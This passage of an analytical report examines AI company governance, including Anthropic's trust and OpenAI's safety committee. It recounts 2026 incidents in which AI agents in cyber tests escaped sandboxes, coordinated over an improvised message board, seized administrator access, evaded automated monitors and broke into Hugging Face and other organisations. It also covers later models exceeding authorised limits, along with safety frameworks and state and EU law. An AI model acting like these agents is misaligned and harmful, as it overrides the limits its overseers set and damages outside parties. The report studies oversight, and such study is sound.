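The founders could not use their 50.1% to restore the old directors, but they could threaten to leave and take staff with them, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. A public fight in the months after the listing could also reduce the value of shares that staff can't yet sell, which might turn staff against the trustees or make both sides keener to settle. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that most existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after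 the listing, and the co-founders can't for up to 365. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but they hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that these rights don't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, about $70 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, and a long delay to an important model would make them harder to pay even if no supplier applied pressure.

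Public investors could sell their shares or sue. A lawsuit would be difficult, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and warned investors before they bought that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The trustees would be facing what Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, called "the real test". She said it "emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

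### Who can change or end the trust's powers?

Opponents of the delay could also try to take away the trust's right to elect directors. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that the company had published too little for outsiders to know how easily they could do so. It concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes.

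The private company's charter later supplied some figures. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, there were two routes to changing the trust's powers without its consent:

- several groups of shareholders had to agree, including holders of half of the Series A preferred stock (shares sold to early investors) and 75% of the votes attached to the other preferred stock;
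- or holders of 85% of all general voting power had to agree, leaving out any votes attached to Class T.

These are high thresholds, but non-voting shares didn't count towards them, so large investors without votes couldn't help to abolish the trust or protect it.

According to a Harvard Law paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but has not resolved the tension between mission and profit. The paper emphasizes that, unlike at OpenAI, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the arrangement. Investors may be more willing to fund a company if they can end such an arrangement when the trustees prove incompetent. But anyone who wants the trust to restrain investors will see this power as a weakness.

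The listing brought a new charter, so the old percentages can't be assumed to apply. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for amendment for Class T and Class F. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and it has planned for a future in which Class T no longer exists. Even if someone who did not share the company's mission acquired the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

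Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes from a close reading of the October prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The share classes are consistent with his conclusion. Anthropic created Class E shares for employees and limited their votes to certain matters, which could plausibly include changes to the trust's powers.

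If he is right, the main threat to the trust now comes from Anthropic's founders and employees. In 2024 the worry was that investors might abolish the trust to protect their profits, but most new investors now hold Class A shares, which don't carry enough votes to outvote the founders, or Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. Founders and employees know the company better than investors do and may care more about safety, but theirs are the decisions the trust is supposed to check.

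Requiring employee support would stop the founders from abolishing the trust on their own, but it would offer much less protection in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023. On Mowshowitz's reading, employees who sided with the founders could help them win by voting, without having to threaten to resign.

Given the filing, the 2024 criticism is only partly right. The trust elects most of the board, so it isn't powerless, and it can act against the wishes of most stockholders for as long as its rights last. But it still holds this power only while others allow it to, and those others are not the stockholders the criticism described.

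### When the founders leave

The founders' majority can end while Anthropic is still a public company. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The process would take about 18 months. Dissolving the founders' company can also end the arrangement.

Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If Class T still existed, the trust would keep its appointment rights and would probably become the most powerful party in the company, because the founders would no longer have a guaranteed majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

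At the same time, the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. This would slow a hostile takeover, because a buyer can usually replace only about a third of such a board each year. The staggered terms would matter most if both special classes had disappeared, because a buyer couldn't win control through board elections while the trust elects a majority.

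One of the better arguments for the design is that it helps protect the company from a buyer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, their duties to shareholders required them to accept his offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic may consider more than the price. Most of Anthropic's directors would also owe their seats to trustees who gain nothing from a sale.

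Gadinis is more cautious about safety, where he thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point, according to HeadTopics. A board can also refuse a takeover bid more easily than it can stop a risky release, because a large sale normally needs the directors' approval, while a release can go ahead without it.

### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but the two early trustees with the clearest backgrounds in it left within a year. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at a US government institute. He now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

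Their departures left Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson as the remaining trustees. Anthropic later appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has a background in law and international affairs. By October 2026, Bahl, Robinson and Cuéllar had also left, and Shah was the only trustee from 2023 still serving.

None of the four current trustees is mainly known for research on AI safety. Stubbs comes closest to having a technical background in the subject. He has written about how AI models can make research harder to reproduce by giving different answers to the same question. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

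Anthropic could reply that the trustees' main job is to choose directors. Bernanke made decisions with incomplete information during a financial crisis, and Shah and Fontaine run organisations. People with this experience may be better than a machine-learning researcher at judging whether a candidate will stand up to a chief executive. They can also use outside reviewers to check technical claims.

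This defence of the trust is reasonable in ordinary times but weaker in the dispute over Monday's release. The trustees would have to decide within days whether the testers' doubt was serious enough to justify removing directors. If they had to rely on Anthropic's executives to explain the evidence, they would be depending on the people they were thinking of overruling. The directors they have chosen, who include the heads of a drug company and a data company, would also need help with the technical questions. The trustees could fill the vacant fifth seat with someone able to interpret the test results for them.

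## How did these bodies act in the incidents and pauses of 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. As far as outsiders can tell, employees and executives made those decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversaw the review of the most serious incident, but it is unclear whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Neither Anthropic's board nor its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has a documented role in that company's response.

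### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In early summer OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools, and turned off many of the usual safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open access to the internet. Some agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face to look for solutions to the tests. According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Some also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

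OpenAI employees saw the first signs in late May, about six weeks before the breach. An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reach the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation and found the message board again. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. The agents were probing OpenAI's own network and sharing what they found, though the advice may have seemed reasonable because an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to probe computer systems.

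On 4 July the agents' heavy activity brought down the internal service that hosted the message board. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

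The restart was the most consequential of these decisions, and OpenAI's published accounts don't identify who approved it. Staff fixed the flaw they had found, much as they would after a human attacker broke in. Apparently nobody with the power to keep the tests stopped asked whether the models' behaviour made it unsafe to continue. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although one team had seen it in May and responders saw it again in June.

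OpenAI judged itself slightly differently in two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "should have". Not For Private Gain goes further and argues that the published details strongly suggest the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. Some of that is hindsight, because the agents got out in July through a flaw nobody knew about. But OpenAI could have kept the tests off for more than two days without foreseeing the flaw.

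OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. It later replayed the incident with its newer monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so a new kind of misconduct would be a harder test.

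### Discovery, disclosure and outside review

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. The rest of the response went as follows:

- On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face yet.
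- On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and blocked anyone from running it again.
- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in public.
- By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models.
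- On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family and shut it down.

The last entry matters for any body that can order a halt. If the SSC had ordered OpenAI to stop using these models on 20 July, the company might still have needed nine days to comply fully, because it did not know everything that was running. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

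Outsiders soon asked for more information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a technical report and brought in three outside organisations. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the findings, but it had been retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published their own 91-page analysis on 26 August.

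OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day the tests resumed and leaves out what the team saw in May, the advice of 27 June, most of the work on the July outage and everything OpenAI did after it discovered the breach. The two groups were also studying the agents' behaviour rather than the managers'. They did find that the agents evaded automated checks but put less effort into avoiding people, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports. More attention from staff might therefore have caught the agents earlier.

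OpenAI is reviewing for itself how its staff handled the warnings. No outside organisation has published an examination of those decisions.

### What the SSC did about the breach

OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the SSC was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the company's tighter controls and their effects. A week later, OpenAI said it would go through the completed review with the SSC and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The August technical report says the investigation and repairs had been "subject to review" through these established processes.

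The committee received briefings and oversaw an investigation. OpenAI has not said that the committee ordered anything, changed any plan or disagreed with management, though it may have done all three in private. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the agents in May, in June or after the outage of 4 July. If nobody did, the members could not have objected to the restart, but they might still have asked earlier which tests the monitors covered.

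The main model was also never meant for release, so no launch would have brought the matter to the SSC's attention. The employees on call made the first decisions.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, citing the breach among other incidents. The evidence for this is thin, because the published accounts of the unsafe test are at least as consistent with staff underestimating the model as with the company putting money first.

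OpenAI has changed its rules so that employees responding to one of its monitors' most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By contrast, on 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company also plans to decide who may end a run and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July.

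### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to release

A few weeks later, executives faced a decision about a model they did mean to release. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day. It paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Help Net Security noted that Astra did not yet have a formal Critical label.

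On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and the doubt about Astra, so it is hard to say how much of the slowdown either would have caused alone.

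These pauses were partial. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it already met the new requirements, and OpenAI gave priority to safety work when it moved other projects to more secure systems. Even if executives hoped the pauses would help the company's reputation, they lost research time as a result. The company also estimated that its new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

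OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it formally designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, and limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

OpenAI's evidence included two comparisons between Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did.

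Both results are improvements, but neither shows whether Astra was safe enough. About one in twelve of the trick requests still got past the model, which is why OpenAI also filters requests and watches accounts for abuse. The second test covered a kind of misconduct the company already knew about and had trained against, and OpenAI has warned that future incidents may not resemble this one.

In all three announcements, OpenAI identified the decision-maker only as "we". Under the framework, the SAG should have made a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate should have decided. OpenAI mentioned neither the SAG nor the SSC when it described these steps. The SSC probably looked at Astra before its release, given the "final review" that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, mentioned in his testimony. It is not known when it did so, or whether it also considered the restart on 28 August.

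### Were there safeguards ready for the Critical level?

When doubts about Astra arose, the April 2025 framework still had no standard for Critical safeguards, although OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI did not update it in time and improvised its measures for Astra "at the moment of need".

On 7 August, OpenAI instead described the framework as a guide for spotting progress in capabilities and then planning what to do as they emerged. It pointed out that it had taken a similar approach in June 2025, when it prepared stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology. When it announced the rewrite on 18 August, it moved towards accepting the criticism by saying that it needed a broader approach.

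The announcement of 1 September came closest to a specification. Safeguards for a model like Astra had to prevent malicious people from using it for serious cyberattacks, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, during development as well as after release. These aims are sensible, but they don't include a standard for how reliable the prevention or how quick the detection must be.

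It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had set such a standard. Read literally, the promise took effect when the company designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI made that designation, described the safeguards and declared them sufficient on the same day, so it could argue that it had no reason to halt. If that reading is right, the promise has little force, because a company can wait to designate a model as Critical until its safeguards are ready.

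OpenAI slowed down during the weeks of doubt, before a literal reading of the promise required it to. The critics have a stronger argument about the missing standard. If OpenAI had written one in 2025, the SAG or the SSC could have held the company to a test it chose before it had a finished product to sell. OpenAI could reasonably reply that such a standard would have been out of date, since the events of July exposed weaknesses its staff had not foreseen. Those weaknesses would be a good reason to revise a standard, but they are a weaker reason for not having written one.

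### The September training pause

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July the company had taken a week after the attack to realise that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It had already disclosed other cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press), which left the company to decide when it was confident enough.

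During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, and staff made repairs. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out harder routes.

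The public learned of the restart about three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company therefore seems to have relied mainly on its own tests when it decided to restart.

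OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause on 28 September, proposes a stricter requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company resumed training three days later, and it is unclear whether it had prepared such a document. If it had prepared one in early July, someone would at least have had to write down why it was safe to continue.

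### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside

Also on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

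Four weeks earlier, the company had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised limits. The next version did worse at this, so a good result for one model doesn't guarantee the same for its successor.

In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner called OpenAI's decision to stop training a good one. She had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 and has little reason to flatter the company. She also said that there was no settled science of developing AI safely, that all the companies were improvising, and that each had to make these choices with competitors close behind.

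OpenAI had some reason to want credit for caution that week. It made the announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Still, the company gave up the planned release of a flagship product, and it had found the problem in its own tests before any customer could use the model.

By then Paul Christiano had been on the SSC for almost three weeks. The committee might have asked for this delay, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards. Jain's explanation doesn't show which of these happened, because she runs a safety team at the company and does not speak for the committee.

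### The test breaches at Anthropic and Meta

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, these models were accidentally run without a sandbox, so they did not have to escape from one. The campaign considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of the summer in scope, sophistication and impact.

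In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had responded by halting external cyber evaluations and by pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Management could do all this under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy without asking the directors or trustees. The trustees should have heard about the breaches in their regular briefings. It isn't clear whether they heard before the public did, or whether they or the board's safety and risk committee asked for the pauses.

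Meta disclosed around the start of August that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system, and blamed a configuration mistake by an independent testing company, according to a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The report lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the companies with recent incidents, but not Google.

### Who noticed and who decided

| Episode | Who first noticed | Who is documented as deciding | What is undisclosed |
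|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings at OpenAI, May to July | An internal team in May; a monitoring tool in June | On-call staff, who advised on 27 June that stopping was not required | Who approved the restart on 7 July; whether the SSC knew of the warnings |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with no person or body named; the SSC oversaw the review | Whether the SSC required any measure |
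| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI, with no person or body named | The SAG's recommendation; the SSC's part in the restart and release |
| September training pause | OpenAI's monitors, then an employee | OpenAI, with no person or body named | Who approved the restart on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI; the head of safety systems gave the reasons | Whether the SSC asked for the delay |
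| Anthropic's test breaches | Anthropic, by its own account | Anthropic, with no person or body named | When the board and the LTBT learned of them; whether either asked for the pauses |
| Meta's test breach | Unclear | Nobody | Whether directors had any part |

### Do halts ordered by management show that oversight works?

A committee with the power to stop a release may rarely need to use it, because executives will hold back a model they expect the committee to refuse. Kolter's testimony is consistent with this. After the SSC had twice formally requested a delay, OpenAI's executives would have known that the committee was willing to object.

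But executives had other reasons to stop. They had to secure their systems, reassure customers and lawmakers, and avoid a second breach. Anthropic also paused some of its work, although neither its trust nor its board's safety committee has a disclosed power to halt a release. So a company can evidently pause work without a body like the SSC.

A pause is therefore weaker evidence of an effective safety committee if the company would probably have paused anyway. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that after a breach as public as the one at Hugging Face, 95% of companies with an effective committee would pause training, and so would 85% of companies without one. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI's committee was effective should raise that estimate to only about 53% after learning of the pause (95 ÷ 180).

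The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the model had caused no public disaster and fewer companies would have held it back. If the figures were 60% and 30%, the same person's estimate would rise to about 67%. Even that would be too high if the safety staff had persuaded the chief executive on their own. The decision would then be a good sign about the company's internal safety work, but it would not show what happens when the chief executive disagrees.

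The summer's failures don't prove that the SSC is useless either. Its members may have heard nothing until 20 July and pressed management hard after that. A company could show this by publishing when it informed the committee and what the members asked for, without revealing anything an attacker could use.

Outsiders would learn more from the restarts than from the halts. Once a breach is in the news, executives and directors both have good reasons to stop. They are more likely to disagree when engineers report that they have fixed the problem, because executives are losing time to competitors, while directors who may consider only the mission are freer to ask for more evidence. OpenAI restarted important work on 7 July, 28 August and 1 October, but it has not said whether the SSC approved any of these restarts beforehand.

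## What does the law require of these structures?

The law requires companies to assign responsibility for catastrophic risk, but it leaves most of the design to them. European rules require companies to make someone responsible for the risk and to inform the board about it. California makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Under Delaware's company law, directors are expected to make an honest effort at oversight. None of these rules requires a company to have a committee that can stop a release. A White House accord of September 2026 calls for a board committee and an outside auditor, but companies signed it voluntarily.

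### The European Union: someone must be responsible

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act another way.

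The Code's eighth commitment covers internal governance. A signatory must assign four kinds of responsibility:

- oversight of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk;
- ownership of each risk, which means managing it day to day;
- support and monitoring for the people who own the risks;
- assurance, which means checking whether all this works and telling the board or a similar body.

The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code lets companies decide who provides the assurance and how. They think an internal audit unit could provide it.

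Signatories to the Code also commit to go ahead with developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is a real limit that applies before release, but each company writes its own criteria and makes the judgement itself.

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

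OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its models in the EU and makes that company's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk "for EU purposes". The Irish directors might refuse to offer a model in Europe, but the document gives them no stated power over training in the United States, where a model could do harm before it was offered to European customers.

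### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow the framework's procedures. The legislature did not specify these practices, so a committee like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would qualify, but a compliance officer with no power over releases might too.

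The act's whistleblower rules come closest to regulating boards. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reporting is slow for a fast-moving problem. If an OpenAI employee had reported anonymously in late May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet, the company could have waited until late August to tell the directors, six weeks after the agents attacked Hugging Face.

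Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Only the state's attorney general can sue for a breach of the act, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in early 2026, it closely follows California's model, so it too relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves. The state's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

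Illinois goes further in SB 315, which requires independent audits. In a review of the state laws, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions safety audits only for Illinois. An audit requirement makes it harder for a company to claim falsely that it follows its framework. Without one, California's attorney general depends largely on what companies publish, what they report after an incident and what employees disclose. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a promised review never took place. But an auditor who checks a company only against its own framework won't flag commitments that the framework lacks.

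More rules may follow. In October 2026 California enacted laws setting up a process to validate AI auditors. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. OpenAI wants a federal law. In June it proposed what it called "reverse federalism", writing the Californian, New York and Illinois measures into a national framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

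### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

California's statute leaves capability thresholds to each large developer, which must set its own, publish them and comply with them. A company that departs from its published framework breaks the law, even if no one is harmed.

Under this approach, lawmakers don't have to guess which tests will matter in two years, and companies can improve their methods without waiting for a new statute. It is also much easier for the attorney general to prove that a company skipped a test it had promised to run than to prove that its model was too dangerous to release.

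The law's weakness is that it exposes careful companies to more legal risk. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every frontier model before release, and another writes that it may consult outside experts. Under pressure to launch, the first skips the outside test for one model out of ten. The second never consults anyone. Only the first has broken the law, because it didn't do what it said it would, and it could owe up to $1 million. Its lawyer would probably suggest changing "will" to "may" in the next edition.

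Some parts of the law, however, discourage companies from weakening their commitments. In California, a company's framework must address a fixed list of subjects, including how the company uses outside assessors, so it can't leave that subject out. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Customers, employees and journalists also notice when a company drops a commitment.

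California's $1 million fine is also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that much about every ten minutes. Executives may care more about an official finding that they broke their own safety rules, or about internal messages that a lawsuit would reveal. Those risks still rise with the number of definite promises a company makes.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It serves as the company's framework under California's act and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains in use. The campaign Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one and lists four practices that it considers missing or weaker. It also points out that OpenAI faces penalties in California for breaking the newer framework.

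| Practice | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Are the critics right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development | OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | No such rule; OpenAI may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable | Yes, although they leave out the condition in the older rule |
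| Outside testing | OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testing is available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Yes, but OpenAI could already decide that no test was needed |
| The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Approves threat models; assesses thresholds and safeguards | Gives recommendations that inform OpenAI's written justification; may propose changes to the framework | Mostly; the SAG is still there, but without clear responsibility for these assessments |
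| Internal use | Covers major agents that only employees use, and Critical models during development | Covers internal models "in some cases", for the risk that they get round oversight | Yes |

The missing halt rule matters most. For cyberattacks, OpenAI copied its definition of a Critical model into the new document almost word for word as Tier 3, but left out the duty to stop. When OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model three months later, on 1 September, critics could argue about whether the company had kept its promise to halt, but California's attorney general had no such promise to enforce under the newer framework. The attorney general could only have argued that the remaining risk was unacceptable, which is a far harder case to make.

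The newer text removes OpenAI's promise of outside testing. This change is smaller than it looks, because in the Preparedness Framework OpenAI promised outside tests only for models that it thought warranted them.

The SAG's position is harder to judge, because OpenAI tells readers of the new framework that an appendix to the old one has "additional detail" on its decision-making. A regulator might argue that this makes the appendix part of the enforceable document. OpenAI could answer that it was only suggesting further reading. Even if the regulator won, enforcing the appendix would not give the SAG a veto, because the appendix lets the chief executive decide without the group.

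OpenAI's wording on internal use closely follows California's statute, which also singles out models that circumvent oversight. That wording would probably cover the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release. It might not cover an employee's use of a powerful internal model to plan a cyberattack, because the model would have been following the employee's instructions.

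#### What the critics' list leaves out

The newer framework is stricter in some respects. It uses California's threshold for harm, which is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. It adds harmful manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and has set no tiers for it. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it must write down why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasons would no longer hold. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the newer document has no clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model.

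Changing the newer document takes more steps as well. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process, and the company presents material updates to the SSC and the Irish board and publishes its reasons within 30 days. Both bodies receive the changes "for oversight", so OpenAI doesn't need their approval. Under the older framework, the chief executive or a delegate can approve a change without showing it to any director.

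"Watered-down" is therefore a fair description of the procedures that could constrain management, but not of the range of dangers covered. The older Preparedness Framework was also a weak standard of comparison. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already examined what it requires OpenAI to do and what it merely allows, and concluded that it guaranteed no mitigation (*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*).

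#### Why OpenAI keeps two documents

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The company wants the older framework to advance the science of managing these risks and to cover practices that go beyond the law. It also says the two documents need different definitions because, for example, laws often apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and a company may want to test smaller ones.

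These are sensible reasons for having two documents. If every research goal in a safety framework became a legal duty, companies would publish fewer goals. Anthropic also deals with California's requirements in separate documents, so OpenAI's approach is not unusual. The newer framework closely matches the statute, which suggests that lawyers may have written only what the law required, without setting out to remove particular promises.

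But OpenAI's reasons don't explain why it left out the halt rule. The rule is one line long, it deals with the most dangerous models, and OpenAI says it still applies. Copying it would have had little downside unless the company wanted to be free to depart from the rule without a penalty. OpenAI had that incentive whether or not anyone there thought of it in those terms.

The older framework, the Preparedness Framework, may still have some legal force. OpenAI has written that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". If it ignored the Preparedness Framework while saying this, California's attorney general could accuse it of making a misleading statement. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have separate agreements with OpenAI about the SSC.

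### Delaware's duty of oversight

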